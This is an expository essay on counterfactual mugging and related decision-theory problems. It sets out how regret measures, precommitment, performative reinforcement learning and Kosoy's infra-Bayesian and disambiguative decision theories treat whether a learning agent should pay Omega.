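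Against an extrapolating Omega, the two measures rank paying and refusing in opposite order. By the usual definition, an agent that always pays has a regret of $50 a round, because the definition holds the heads money fixed while the agent keeps its $100 on every tails. An agent that always refuses has no regret. Policy regret is zero for the payer and $4,950 a round for the refuser. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether an algorithm with no policy regret must also have no regret of the usual kind, and the payer is a simple counterexample. Arora and colleagues give a harsher example of how the usual measure can mislead, in which an algorithm keeps its regret low by provoking the opponent into inflicting the maximum loss forever, so that every alternative looks equally bad.

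Their remedy resembles the block test. The algorithm plays one action for a batch of rounds, treats the average loss as a single observation and only then reconsiders. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of past rounds and the batches are longer than that, batching turns any algorithm with low ordinary regret into one with low policy regret. For a choice among a fixed set of actions, policy regret then grows no faster than about T^(2/3) over T rounds, so average regret per round tends to zero. Their theorem concerns opponents that react to actions. The method also suits the Omega that reads the present policy, because an agent that always pays, or always refuses, throughout a batch has a policy that its actions fully reveal. The agent is therefore choosing between two slot machines, one worth $4,950 a round on average and the other worth nothing.

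No algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that uses the player's first move to set the losses for all later rounds. In the mugging, Omega might similarly never again reward an agent that has refused once. An agent that refused in order to tell W1 from W2 would then lose any later rewards. A cautious agent has a reason to try paying first, since a block of ten rounds costs it about $500 on average in the worst case, but it cannot rule out that refusing even once would be disastrous.

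Performative reinforcement learning studies the same gap under another name. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced it for settings where a learner's policy changes the rewards and workings of its environment. The basic method is to find the best policy for the current environment, deploy it, let the environment respond, and repeat. The paper proves that, under some assumptions and with a regulariser (an added term that makes the problem better behaved), this converges to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is best in the environment it brings about. In the mugging, the method fails immediately. Whatever p is at the start, the best response to fixed heads money is to refuse. Omega then stops paying, and refusing is still the best response.

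Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look instead for the policy that earns most once the environment has adapted to it. Their algorithm estimates the slope by comparing the measured values of whole policies that differ slightly. In the mugging, it would subtract V(p − δ) from V(p + δ), divide by 2δ and get 4,950, without knowing how Omega works. They prove that the algorithm gets close to the best policy in a reasonable number of steps if the environment changes smoothly with the policy, the agent visits every state often enough, and the environment shifts little compared with the strength of a regulariser that rewards random behaviour. The last condition is demanding, and the mugging might not meet it because being a payer earns so much. The agent can still learn to pay, because V rises in a straight line with p and following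 the slope from any starting point leads to p = 1.

The experiments closest to the repeated mugging use other problems. Basu and colleagues ran their algorithm and two stability-seeking methods for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds each. Their algorithm reached an average return of about 18, while one of the other methods stayed near 0 and the other improved little. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues also compares whole policies, choosing from a grid of probabilities of taking one box against a predictor that reads the probability, but it had nothing left to learn. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that unmodified basic learning agents, trained on a version of Newcomb's problem, learned to choose the action with the highest expected utility. None of these tests has rounds like the heads rounds of the mugging, in which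 the agent's payment depends on a choice it does not get to make.

### What repetition leaves unsettled

Even an agent that has finished learning may refuse to pay. Suppose it is certain that it is in W1 and that Omega reads its policy afresh each round. When the coin lands tails, the agent has already missed that round's prize, and refusing saves $100. If it decides each round separately, its decision now does not affect what Omega will find in later rounds, so by its current probabilities it should refuse. The same reasoning applies at every later tails, so the agent earns nothing in W1 even though it knows how it could earn $4,950 a round. The block learner avoids this because it chooses a policy for the whole block and does not reconsider partway through. Repetition can therefore teach the agent that Omega rewards payers, but against an Omega that reads policies, the agent must also choose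 among policies. Against the extrapolating Omega, the agent can decide round by round and still pay, because each refusal costs it money later.

How often Omega tosses a new coin also matters. Suppose it does so only every k rounds, and the agent again pays until it first sees heads. In W1 the agent still has no regret. In W0 it pays through one stretch of tails on average before heads shows that Omega doesn't pay. This costs $100 × k, or at most $100 × k/T a round over T rounds. If Omega comes every week and tosses once a year, the average cost is $5,200, which is negligible over a long enough life. In the same-coin case the next toss never comes, so the bound guarantees nothing. After tails, paying yields −$100 a round and refusing yields zero, however long the blocks are, so even the block learner settles on refusing. An agent whose coin landed heads would soon find out whether Omega pays,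 but Omega never asks that agent for anything.

In the one-off case there are no blocks to compare. An agent might still have good evidence about Omega, perhaps from a long series of fresh-coin muggings that ends with one last toss. It would then know that Omega rewards payers, but if that toss lands tails, neither paying nor having a habit of paying can earn it anything, because there are no later rounds.

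## The view that a single mugging is not a fair test of a learner

Kosoy questioned whether learning theory ought to produce an agent that pays, rather than concluding from her argument that the theory needs repair because it cannot. In the thread under Finnveden's post, she wrote that she was not convinced counterfactual mugging is one of the "fair" problems, those that "any sophisticated agent should be able to solve". The agents that interest her start out ignorant and care enough about later rounds to have time to learn. Such an agent should be judged by whether it has low regret over a long life in a learnable class, and Nesov's version of the mugging gives it nothing to learn from.

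### What makes a problem fair

The idea of a fair problem comes from an older dispute over Newcomb's problem. People who take only the opaque box usually end up far richer than people who take both. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis still thought it rational to take both, because the million is either already there or not, and the agent has no choice about whether to get it. Schwarz agrees, since taking both guarantees $1,000 more, and accepts that almost everyone who irrationally takes one box ends up richer. Defenders of this position tend to add that the predictor rewards irrational people.

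Yudkowsky replied to that charge in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), arguing that Omega rewards everyone it expects to take one box, however they reach that decision, so anyone who envies the one-boxers can take one box too. He contrasted Omega with a being that rewards only people born with a certain gene, and with one that rewards only people who list their options in English and choose the last in alphabetical order, and gives nothing to someone who makes the same choice for another reason.

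The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes, rejects that last step. His character Rachel takes the $1,000 and admits that she wishes she were the type who refuses it. Joyce argues that she envies the refusing type's options, and that wishing for those options does not commit her to thinking that refusing is the right choice for anybody.

Yudkowsky and Soares used the same distinction when they compared decision theories. They accept that no theory does well on every problem, because someone can always invent a problem that punishes all agents except those that choose alphabetically. They still consider Newcomb's problem fair, because the predictor acts on the agent's decision regardless of how the agent reached it.

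Counterfactual mugging meets Yudkowsky's standard of fairness, because two agents that would both pay on tails get the same $10,000 on heads, whatever theory each follows. Kosoy's standard also requires that the agent be able to discover how its payoffs depend on its decisions. Someone who rejects her conclusion can therefore accept that the mugging is unlearnable and still call it fair in Yudkowsky's sense.

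In January 2019, Leong asked where to draw the line between fair and unfair problems in a post titled *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*. In "agent simulates predictor", a variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, which can only foresee agents whose reasoning is simple enough. The payoff depends on how the agent thinks, so the problem looks unfair. One person replied with three formal classes of fair problems for UDT, all basically equivalent. One of them contains single-player games on a tree of choices and chance events. Counterfactual mugging fits this class if Omega's prediction on heads counts as a second point at which the agent chooses, and the agent can't tell it from a real request.

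Another reply described a long series of these problems in which the agent and predictor both know the full history. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever the agent's source code, so only the policy would matter. This argument is closer to Kosoy's approach because it relies on repetition. But it is about what the predictor can learn about the agent, while her doubt about the mugging is about what the agent can learn about the predictor.

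Kosoy was not convinced that "agent simulates predictor" was fair either. She had once joked, half seriously, about a predictor made of a single line of code that always defects (refuses to cooperate), with the comment "I am defecting only because I know you will defect." Her serious point was that a predictor can be so weak that its prediction means nothing. The joke also applies to the mugging after tails, because as far as the agent can observe, Omega's account of what it would have done on heads is like that comment, an explanation attached to a request for $100.

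Calling a problem unfair can also be an excuse for not solving it. One participant in Leong's discussion saw little use in defining a class of fair problems, and thought we should look for the decision theory that makes the best trade-offs on the problems agents will actually face. Leong answered that such classes have been productive, since one led to causal decision theory and another to a rival theory.

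The objection has some force, because Alice's card game has the same structure as the mugging and doesn't require a superhuman predictor. But Alice plays more than one hand, and over many deals she can learn how much she loses by showing her low cards. Kosoy also accepts that a sophisticated agent might have reason to prepare for muggings if it suspects that its world contains them. She claims only that a learner's refusal to pay in a one-off mugging doesn't show that it is badly designed.

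### Making Omega's rule testable

Kosoy suggested letting the agent precommit as one way to make the mugging learnable again, and was interested in what precommitment lets an agent find out. According to LessWrong's wiki, people generally agree that an agent that can precommit should do so, and disagree only about an agent that did not.

Suppose that each round begins with the agent choosing, before a fresh toss, either to bind itself to pay on tails or to stay free and refuse when asked. Any reward from Omega depends on this choice. On average, binding earns $4,950 a round in W1, where Omega keeps its promise, and loses $50 a round in W0, where Omega never rewards anyone. The agent makes the choice in heads rounds as well as tails rounds, so its record shows whether it receives money after binding itself. It therefore needs only a hypothesis about what follows an action it has actually taken,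 rather than one about Omega responding to what it would have done on tails.

Precommitment also helps the policy-gradient learner that drifted towards refusing. Let the agent bind itself with probability c. A round in which it binds itself brings an average of $4,950 in W1, and any other round brings nothing, so the average estimate of the slope is

c × (1/c) × 4,950 + (1 − c) × (−1/(1 − c)) × 0 = 4,950.

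Without precommitment the estimate was −50. The new estimate equals the true slope if Omega goes by the binding itself and ignores the probability c.

Kosoy's incomplete models now apply too. One such model is the hypothesis that binding brings at least $4,950 a round on average, which leaves open what happens to an agent that stays free. If the hypothesis is true, an agent that binds itself every time is guaranteed that average. As Kosoy explained in AXRP's episode 14 (2022), the agent gets at least the guaranteed expected utility as long as the real environment lies somewhere in the convex set of environments the hypothesis allows. An ordinary Bayesian agent generally gets such a guarantee only if the environment matches something in its prior. So in W1 a learner that gives this hypothesis some weight will come to earn at least $4,950 a round on average, which it can do only by binding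 itself nearly always. In W0 the first heads after a binding brings no money, and the learner soon gives the hypothesis little weight.

All this requires many tosses, with a chance to bind before each one. An agent that binds itself once, before a single toss that lands tails, still cannot tell W1 from W0. In Nesov's version, the agent cannot bind itself before the toss at all. Kosoy's remedy therefore gives a learner a related problem that it can solve, but leaves the one-off case unsolved.

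### How long should a commitment last?

Demski worried that such an agent would make stupid commitments before it had learned enough to make sensible ones, and would "screw itself up forever". An agent in W0 that binds itself permanently in the first round loses $50 a round for the rest of its life, so a permanent commitment is a trap. Kosoy replied that commitments must expire after a finite time. An agent in W0 that binds itself for n rounds loses about $50n before it can reconsider, and the average loss per round from that commitment shrinks towards zero over a long life.

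Demski agreed that expiry generally does the right thing, except in games where agents race to commit. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, and the one who first commits to going straight leaves the other little choice but to swerve, so each driver has a reason to commit before thinking much. Demski also hoped to avoid an arbitrary cutoff. Kosoy suggested that the agent might choose any finite cutoff as it goes along.

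Demski then listed some ways to do this. The agent could name a time limit, or a time at which it will name the limit. It could also name an ordinal, a number that extends counting beyond the finite, and then have to name a smaller one at every step. Any such sequence ends after finitely many steps, so the commitment is sure to run out, even if nobody can say in advance when.

He doubted that this freedom would help, because the agent still has to choose well. He compared it with agents that use logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them with further computation. Such an agent could choose its policy for day n after thinking for only f(n) time, where f is a slow-growing function. The slower f grows, the more updateless the agent seems, but the longer it takes to learn to choose well.

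Suppose that f(n) is the base-2 logarithm of n and that the agent acts on the beliefs it had on day f(n). On day 1,000 it uses its beliefs from about day 10, and what it learns on day 20 does not affect its behaviour until day 1,048,576. Demski would not mind a theory that left a number open if a larger number were always better. Here, however, going too far makes the agent worse off, and the theory does not specify where to stop. He thought that choosing a commitment scheme raised a similar problem.

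The trade-off can be calculated for the same-coin case. Suppose the agent commits before the toss to paying in the first n of T rounds. If the coin lands tails, the agent has no reason to renew the commitment when it expires, because renewing would cost $100 a round and bring nothing. It therefore pays in a fraction n/T of the rounds. Its expected regret per round is 4,950(1 − n/T) dollars in W1 and 50n/T dollars in W0. These are the formulas for a learner that pays in a fraction f of the rounds, with f = n/T.

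If n stays fixed while T grows, the agent's regret in W1 approaches the full $4,950 a round. If n grows along with T, the agent is again betting on its prior. With a fresh coin each round the problem disappears, because the agent can renew its commitment before each toss, when the commitment is still worth $4,950.

Demski preferred to start from a good definition of regret and judge commitment schemes by whether they help keep it low. He granted that the prospects did not look good and that it was reasonable to exclude such cases from the fair problems. But he would not give up updateless principles altogether, because he thought the case for them was strong wherever the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

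### An agent that has not learned yet

Demski defended a similar position in December 2019, when Leong asked on LessWrong why an agent should pay in a single mugging that it had no chance to consider beforehand. Demski answered that we first have to ask how the agent came to believe it was in this situation. He said that in a pure one-off case an agent "can do anything at all", because it has not learned yet. It may refuse a few muggings before it settles on paying, and whether those refusals were rational depends on its prior. He thought it clear only that the agent should not keep refusing for ever.

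Demski gave the smoking lesion as an example of a puzzle posed without considering this question. A lesion causes both cancer and a liking for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refrains from smoking because smokers tend to have the lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if the agent lives among others that reason as it does, none of them smokes, so smoking cannot be correlated with the lesion. The agent's beliefs are accurate only if the people around it decide differently and it does not know this. The mugging seems less suspect, because it is easier to explain how an agent could come to know about Omega.

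Leong remarked that Demski's answer sounded a lot like saying that it is reasonable not to pay. In the one-off case, his answer does permit refusing, but it equally permits paying. "Anything at all" is too strong if the agent already has a definite prior and a rule for using it. For example, an updateless agent's prior already settles whether it should pay. Demski's point is better read as the claim that nothing has yet happened to the agent that could make one prior better than another.

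Demski did think that people should favour paying. He argued that when we discuss decision theory we are thinking ahead, while heads and tails are both still possible, so the best way to handle muggings is the one that does best on average. Leong called this circular, because the average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is about whether that branch should count. Demski replied that his argument relied on the fact that we are not yet in the tails branch. Leong answered that we can just as well imagine a mugging that is already under way.

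Leong made the difficulty vivid by raising the stakes. In this version, Omega asks for your hand if the coin lands tails, and would have saved your life if it had landed heads. Demski compared giving up your hand to sacrificing it for someone who would have risked great harm to save you, because you trusted each other. Leong thought this comparison would not persuade an agent that doesn't care about its counterfactual selves. If such an agent is possible, the comparison describes a value that many people hold but gives the agent no reason to adopt it.

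### Learning about Omega from elsewhere

An agent can know a good deal about a problem before facing it for the first time. Leong pointed out that the agent might have watched others meet Omega, or heard about Omega from someone who had proved trustworthy. Demski agreed. Yudkowsky's account of Newcomb's problem already includes such evidence, since Omega has been right on all 100 occasions people have observed.

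Watching others teaches less in the mugging than in Newcomb's problem, where an onlooker sees both what a person chose and what the box contained. In the mugging, each visit shows either how a person answers on tails or what they receive on heads, never both. Suppose 60 per cent of people would pay on tails. In W1, about 60 per cent of those who get heads will then receive $10,000. In another possible world, W3, Omega ignores what people would do and rewards 60 per cent of them at random. An onlooker who sees each stranger visited once would expect the same record in both worlds. One reward is enough to rule out W0, but the onlooker can't tell W1 from W3 however many rewards they see.

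The onlooker needs some other information about the strangers. Suppose half of them come from a town where 90 per cent of people pay and half from a town where 30 per cent do. W1 predicts that, on heads, 90 per cent of people from the first town and 30 per cent from the second will be rewarded, while W3 predicts 60 per cent for both. The agent would still have to work out whether Omega bases its rewards on the town or on the person. Repeated visits to the same people would show which.

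Even fairly weak testimony can be enough to make an updateless agent pay. Suppose the agent gives W1 a probability of half a per cent and W0 the rest, and before the toss it hears a report that is ten times as likely in W1 as in W0. The odds for W1 rise from 1 to 199 to 10 to 199, a probability of nearly 5 per cent. The agent needs only 1 per cent to pay, so it now pays where it would have refused without the report.

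An agent can therefore learn how Omega behaves from indirect evidence. But an agent that updates on tails would still refuse to pay, even if it were certain of W1. For this reason, Leong wanted to set the learning aside. He cared that the agent had the necessary information, and not much about how it got it. Demski thought it was harder to separate the information from how the agent learned it. He expected a learning agent to handle a new problem by generalising from similar ones, much as if it had met the problem many times. If an agent that had heard about Omega acted differently from one that had learned by repetition, he wanted to know why.

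Whether a single mugging is a fair test of a learner depends on how Omega made its predictions while the agent was learning. Suppose the agent has learned to pay over many fresh-coin muggings, and the last toss lands tails. If Omega extrapolated from past answers, the agent has a good reason to treat the last round differently, because this payment cannot bring in money later. If Omega read the agent's policy afresh each round, no single payment ever brought in money, so an agent that paid in the earlier rounds and refuses now has to explain what has changed.

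Demski had raised a similar difficulty with Kosoy about the last Newcomb-like problem an agent expects to meet. The agent has no later rounds to protect, so it takes both boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the opaque box empty. If both sides know which round is last, the same reasoning tends to apply to the earlier rounds too, so the agent loses the gains of many rounds instead of one.

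### Practising on smaller problems

Demski also thought that an agent facing a decision could practise without outside evidence by working through similar problems small enough to compute, just as a chess player imagines a line of play, sees that it loses and chooses another move. The imagined game comes before the real one in what he calls logical time, an ordering of facts by what depends on what. On this view every game is a repeated game, because the agent can always consult simpler versions of it, including versions in which both players have had less time to think.

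In the thread with Kosoy he sketched how this might work. The agent spends the first part of its thinking time training on smaller problems drawn at random, trying only to get the highest score in each. It may notice that in some problems it scores higher by deciding early, so that a predictor can see the decision. In a practice mugging the agent could compute both branches, so it would see the $10,000 that it never sees when a real coin lands tails.

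Whether practice teaches the agent to pay depends on the practice problems and how it scores them. If some of the practice muggings work like W1 and the rest like W0, being a payer earns money on average only when W1's share is above 1 per cent, the same threshold that applies to the agent's prior. Choosing the practice problems therefore in effect sets the agent's confidence in W1. The agent can learn to pay if it scores each game over both branches. But if it scores only what happens after a request, it loses $100 whenever it pays, so it learns to refuse however many of the games work like W1.

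Demski presents logical time as an informal aid to intuition and warns against taking it too seriously. Kosoy was not convinced that a theory of agents should be judged by problems with logic inserted ad hoc. She could accept that this kind of practice makes some agents pay and still ask what evidence led them to choose those practice problems.

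## The view that hypotheses should let the world depend on the agent's policy

Letting the agent precommit turns the mugging into a problem that ordinary learning methods can handle. Another approach leaves the mugging unchanged and gives the learner a richer set of hypotheses. In the 2019 thread under Finnveden's post, Kosoy thought this would fail because her incomplete models could not express the assumption that Omega responds to a counterfactual. She and Appel have since developed infra-Bayesianism, in which that assumption is an ordinary hypothesis, and an agent that holds it pays.

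### From actions to policies

In standard reinforcement learning, a hypothesis's predictions depend only on what the agent has actually done and seen, so it cannot describe what Omega does on heads. When two agents meet Omega for the first time and the coin lands heads, their records are identical because neither has done anything yet. But Omega gives $10,000 to an agent who would have paid on tails and nothing to one who would have refused.

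The obvious fix is to let the probabilities depend on the agent's whole policy as well. In W1, where Omega keeps its promise, the possible histories are "heads, rewarded" and "tails, paid" if the policy is to pay. If the policy is to refuse, they are "heads, unrewarded" and "tails, refused". Under either policy, each of the two histories has probability one half.

Listing a distribution for every policy soon becomes impractical. If Omega's behavior depends on ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 1,024 policies to distinguish, and with twenty there are more than a million. The agent also has to be more complex than its hypotheses, so none of them can fully describe a world that contains the agent. In her 2021 AXRP interview, Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism helps with this too, because its credal sets can leave parts of the world unspecified.

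Kosoy gives an example of why the worst case matters when someone is predicting you. Omega offers a bettor three options about some statement X. She can take a bet that wins $2 if X is true and loses $1 if it is false, take the opposite bet, or decline. If she gives X a probability p, the bets are worth 3p − 1 and 2 − 3p dollars. These values add up to $1, so one bet is always worth at least 50 cents and she never declines. But Omega knows which bet she will take and picks an X that makes her lose, so she loses $1 every time. Suppose instead that her hypothesis is the credal set containing every probability for X from 0 to 1. Each bet then loses $1 in the worst case, while declining loses nothing, so she declines. Kosoy concedes that an evidential agent could also avoid the loss by noticing that its choice of bet is correlated with X, so the example counts against an agent that treats X as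 independent of its own choice.

A belief function combines the two ideas by assigning to each policy a set of probability distributions over complete histories, where a history is everything the agent does and sees. The full theory allows more general objects than these sets. Policies are deterministic, but an agent can randomise by tossing a coin as one of its actions.

Suppose the agent knows only that when the coin lands heads, Omega rewards payers at least 90 per cent of the time, and knows nothing about how Omega treats refusers. The belief function assigns paying a set of distributions in which the chance of a reward on heads ranges from 0.9 to 1, and refusing a set in which it ranges from 0 to 1. Paying guarantees an average of at least 0.5 × 0.9 × 10,000 − 50 = $4,450. Refusing guarantees only $0, so the agent pays.

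### Letting the agent prove a prediction wrong

Writing down a belief function for the mugging still seems to require stating what Omega does for each policy. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* gives a construction that avoids this. It treats an incomplete hypothesis as a game against an imaginary opponent, Murphy (after Murphy's law), who settles everything the hypothesis leaves open in the way worst for the agent.

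In each round of the mugging, Murphy guesses before the toss whether the agent would pay, and the agent cannot see the guess. On heads, the agent gets the prize if Murphy guessed that it would pay. On tails, Omega asks for the money, and the agent's answer shows whether the guess was right. A right guess changes nothing, but a wrong one earns the agent a large bonus. Kosoy sets the prize at 1, the payment at 0.1 and the bonus at 2, which gives these average rewards per round:

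| | Murphy guesses that the agent pays | Murphy guesses that the agent refuses | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Agent refuses | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Murphy does best by guessing the agent's policy correctly, because a wrong guess can earn the agent a bonus. The agent can therefore reason as if its policy controlled the guess, which is how updateless decision theory treats Omega's prediction. Kosoy and Appel call the imaginary state in which the agent collects its bonus "Nirvana", and the device is known as the Nirvana trick. The bonus need not be infinite. With Nesov's payoffs, paying is better than refusing if the bonus is more than $100, and it guarantees the full expected value of $4,950 if the bonus is at least $10,000.

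The construction also works if Omega sometimes makes mistakes, since noise can be added to Murphy's guess before it affects the prize. An Omega that responds to the agent's probability of paying is harder to model, because a single answer can't prove a guess about a probability wrong. For that case, Kosoy proposes running a statistical test on a long series of guesses and rewarding the agent if the guesses fail.

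One reader objected that the bonus describes a different problem. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box when the predictor expected it to take two gets nothing, but Kosoy had given it an enormous reward. Kosoy answered that the agent should be judged by what it earns. In a repeated problem with a real predictor, the agent earns as much as one that follows functional decision theory, whatever it imagines about Nirvana. If the predictor did make a mistake and no bonus came, the agent would learn that its hypothesis was false. The reader suggested a friendlier way to picture the bonus, as a billion dollars that Omega's inventor offers to anyone who proves Omega wrong.

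Another critic asked why one shouldn't simply cross out the cases that the bonus is meant to make the agent ignore. Kosoy's later versions do this by giving zero probability to everything that follows an action contradicting the prediction, which leaves the remaining histories with a total probability of less than one. The same critic thought that the theory only returns what its user puts in, since the hypothesis already includes the assumption that Omega predicts correctly. That is true of any single hypothesis, but Kosoy's reply depends on what happens when an agent holds many hypotheses and has to learn which are true.

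### Pseudocausal problems

Infra-Bayesianism distinguishes hypotheses by how the world can depend on the agent. A causal hypothesis contains only worlds that respond to the agent's actions and do not depend directly on its policy. An acausal hypothesis can assign any set of distributions to any policy.

Pseudocausal hypotheses lie between these. They use the same set of distributions over complete histories for every policy, and the agent's policy matters only by ruling out the histories that contradict it. For the mugging, the set contains the payer's distribution, the refuser's distribution and all mixtures of the two. A policy of paying rules out "tails, refused", and a policy of refusing rules out "tails, paid". The Nirvana trick converts a pseudocausal hypothesis into a causal one by sending the agent to Nirvana whenever it departs from the history.

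Kosoy also defines "pseudocausal" for problems. K(π) is the distribution over histories that results if the agent's policy is π. A problem is pseudocausal if K(π′) equals K(π) whenever K(π) gives probability 1 to histories that fit another policy π′. Outcomes then cannot depend on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero. Counterfactual mugging satisfies this condition. "Heads, rewarded" fits a policy of refusing, because the agent makes no choice on heads, but "tails, paid" does not. The payer's distribution therefore gives probability only one half to histories that fit refusing, and the refuser's distribution gives probability only one half to histories that fit paying.

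Some versions of Newcomb's problem fail the test. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. Suppose Omega puts the million in the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the million there, would leave the $1,000 behind. Suppose also that everyone takes both boxes when the large one is empty. An agent that would also take both when the large box is full always finds it empty and leaves with $1,000. Its history also fits the policy of taking only the large box when it is full, but an agent with that policy would have found the million. The outcome depends on what an agent would do on seeing the million, a situation the first agent never reaches.

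A little noise makes the problem pseudocausal. If Omega fills the large box 1 per cent of the time even for an agent that would take both boxes, that agent sometimes sees the million and takes both, which contradicts the other policy.

Kosoy leans towards excluding the version without noise from the problems a good agent should solve. An agent that sees something impossible under its hypothesis should discard the hypothesis, because otherwise it would never correct its mistakes. In the version without noise, an agent that had come to expect an empty box would have to keep to a plan made for an event of probability zero in order to take one box. Kosoy thinks a real agent is never certain enough of its situation for such a plan to make sense. The critic of the Nirvana trick expected more of learning agents, and Kosoy replied that there is probably an impossibility theorem to be found. She also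 corrected herself on one point, noting that agents in infra-Bayesian physicalism, a later form of the theory, would take one box in a repeated version of the problem. So it is still unsettled exactly which problems a good agent should solve.

However, counterfactual mugging is a fair problem by the test of pseudocausality, at least when it repeats. In 2019 Kosoy was not convinced that it was fair.

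### Disambiguative decision theory

In 2025 Kosoy presented a compact form of the decision rule, which she calls disambiguative decision theory (DDT). The agent has one belief Θ, a set of distributions over histories (or a generalisation of one), and a loss L that is never negative. It chooses the policy π that minimises

max over θ in Θ of E_θ[1_π × L],

where 1_π is 1 for histories that fit π and 0 for the rest. The agent takes each distribution in turn, counts the losses only in histories that fit the policy it is testing, and scores the policy by the largest total. Histories that contradict the policy contribute a loss of zero, so the rule treats a contradiction as harmless. The name comes from the idea that the belief is ambiguous about the agent's policy, and testing a policy removes the ambiguity.

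For the mugging, let the loss be the amount by which the agent falls short of $10,000. It is 0 for "heads, rewarded", 10,000 for "heads, unrewarded", 10,100 for "tails, paid" and 10,000 for "tails, refused". The belief is the set of all mixtures of the payer's and the refuser's distributions. No mixture gives a larger total than both of these distributions, so it is enough to check those two.

| | Testing "pay" | Testing "refuse" |
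|---|---|---|
| Payer's distribution | ½ × 0 + ½ × 10,100 = 5,050 | ½ × 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Refuser's distribution | ½ × 10,000 + 0 = 5,000 | ½ × 10,000 + ½ × 10,000 = 10,000 |
| Worst case | 5,050 | 10,000 |

The agent pays, because a loss of 5,050 is less than a loss of 10,000. The smaller loss corresponds to an average gain of $4,950, as in the original calculation.

This calculation takes place before the toss. An ordinary update on tails would reverse the ranking, since paying would then have a loss of 10,100 and refusing a loss of 10,000. Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this reversal. The agent leaves the tails branch at its original weight of one half and adds to each distribution a constant equal to its weighted loss on heads, which is 0 for the payer's distribution and 5,000 for the refuser's. Paying then has a worst-case loss of 5,050 and refusing 10,000, the same as before the toss, so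 the agent still pays after seeing tails.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy acknowledged that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent update rule, stated in terms of preferences over policies. She said that she and Appel contributed the new mathematical form, the link to regret bounds and reinforcement learning, and the application to problems like Newcomb's.

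Evidential decision theory also ignores worlds in which Omega is wrong, and it gives the same answer as DDT in Newcomb's problem. They differ in the mugging, because an evidential agent conditions on tails in the ordinary way and refuses to pay. Kosoy has also studied which of these theories produce agents that don't want to bind themselves in advance.

Her main theorem is that DDT and functional decision theory agree on any stable problem once it is repeated enough times. Functional decision theory here means choosing the policy π whose own distribution K(π) has the lowest expected loss. A problem is stable if it has a best policy π* such that every policy whose histories all fit π* is also a best policy. All pseudocausal problems are stable.

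Noisy transparent Newcomb shows why repetition matters. The loss here is the shortfall from $1,001,000, the most an agent can get, so it is $1,000 for taking only the large box when it is full and $1,000,000 for taking both boxes when the large one is empty. Omega still fills the large box 1 per cent of the time for agents that would take both.

In a single round, an agent that would take only the full box must also consider the other policy's distribution. The box is empty in 99 per cent of that distribution, and seeing it empty does not contradict the distribution, so the worst case is a loss of 990,000. The policy of taking both boxes has the same worst case, so the agent is indifferent. Over two rounds, the first policy contradicts the other policy's distribution if the full box turns up in either round, so its worst average loss falls to 0.99² × 1,000,000 = 980,100, while the second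 policy's stays at 990,000. Over a thousand rounds, the first policy's worst average loss is about 37,000, which Murphy achieves by predicting the wrong policy in about a hundred of them. With more rounds, it eventually falls to 1,000, the loss from leaving the small box behind.

The proof of a closely related theorem relies on this effect. Each time Murphy makes the best policy do worse than it should, he loses at least a fixed fraction of the remaining probability, because some histories will contradict his guess. If that fraction is 1 per cent, at most 0.99^m remains after m such rounds. He can therefore do this only in a limited number of rounds before the damage stops mattering, and over a long life those rounds barely affect the average. Without noise he loses nothing, so he can predict the worse policy for ever, which is why DDT remains indifferent in transparent Newcomb when Omega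 makes no mistakes.

### Constants and caution

Adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change what most decision rules recommend. It may change what DDT recommends, because a contradicted history keeps its loss of zero while the other losses rise. If losses are measured in dollars, adding c to every loss means treating a contradiction as worth c dollars more than the best real outcome.

Adding a positive constant makes no difference to the ordinary mugging, but it can matter once there is a third option. In an example invented here, the agent can also answer Omega's request with an insult. An insult costs nothing on tails, but on heads Omega takes $90,000 from anyone it predicts would have insulted it. The loss for "heads, punished" is then 100,000, and an agent testing either paying or refusing must consider the insulter's distribution. The tails half of that distribution contradicts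 both policies and counts as zero. The heads half gives both policies a loss of 50,000, which is more than either policy's own expected loss. The agent is therefore indifferent between paying and refusing, even though Omega punishes only insulters.

If 100,000 is added to every loss, the agent pays. The insulter's distribution then gives a loss of 100,000 under either policy, but the worst case is 105,050 for paying and 110,000 for refusing. Any constant above 80,000 has this effect, although the constant has nothing to do with the choice. Repetition also favors paying. Over two rounds with no added constant, the worst average loss is about 26,260 for always paying and 27,500 for always refusing.

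With only two policies, the rule can tie them but never puts the worse one strictly ahead. The better policy's score is the larger of its own expected loss and part of the worse policy's expected loss, and neither can exceed the worse policy's full expected loss. The rule can strictly prefer a worse policy only when there are at least three. Kosoy notes that DDT strictly prefers an inferior policy in a variant of transparent Newcomb.

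Kosoy accepts that the dependence on constants is odd and suspects it is an unavoidable result of learning, though she has not yet made that case. If the constant grows without limit, the agent ignores every distribution that has any chance of contradicting the policy it is testing. She calls this limit idealised DDT. It doesn't depend on constants, and in pseudocausal problems it agrees with functional decision theory without any repetition. However, it treats a one-in-a-trillion chance of contradiction very differently from no chance at all. A learner cannot distinguish the two with any reasonable amount of data, so Kosoy thinks the idealised rule is incompatible with learning.

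Judging by the worst case also makes the agent cautious when it puts its uncertainty about Omega inside a single hypothesis. Suppose its belief spans both W1 and W0, the world in which Omega never rewards anyone. In W0, the agent loses 10,050 on average if it pays and 10,000 if it refuses. These are also the worst cases across both worlds, so the agent refuses. Because a credal set has no weights, the agent would refuse even if it had excellent reasons to think W1 more likely. To use those reasons, it has to treat W1 and W0 as separate hypotheses and give each a probability.

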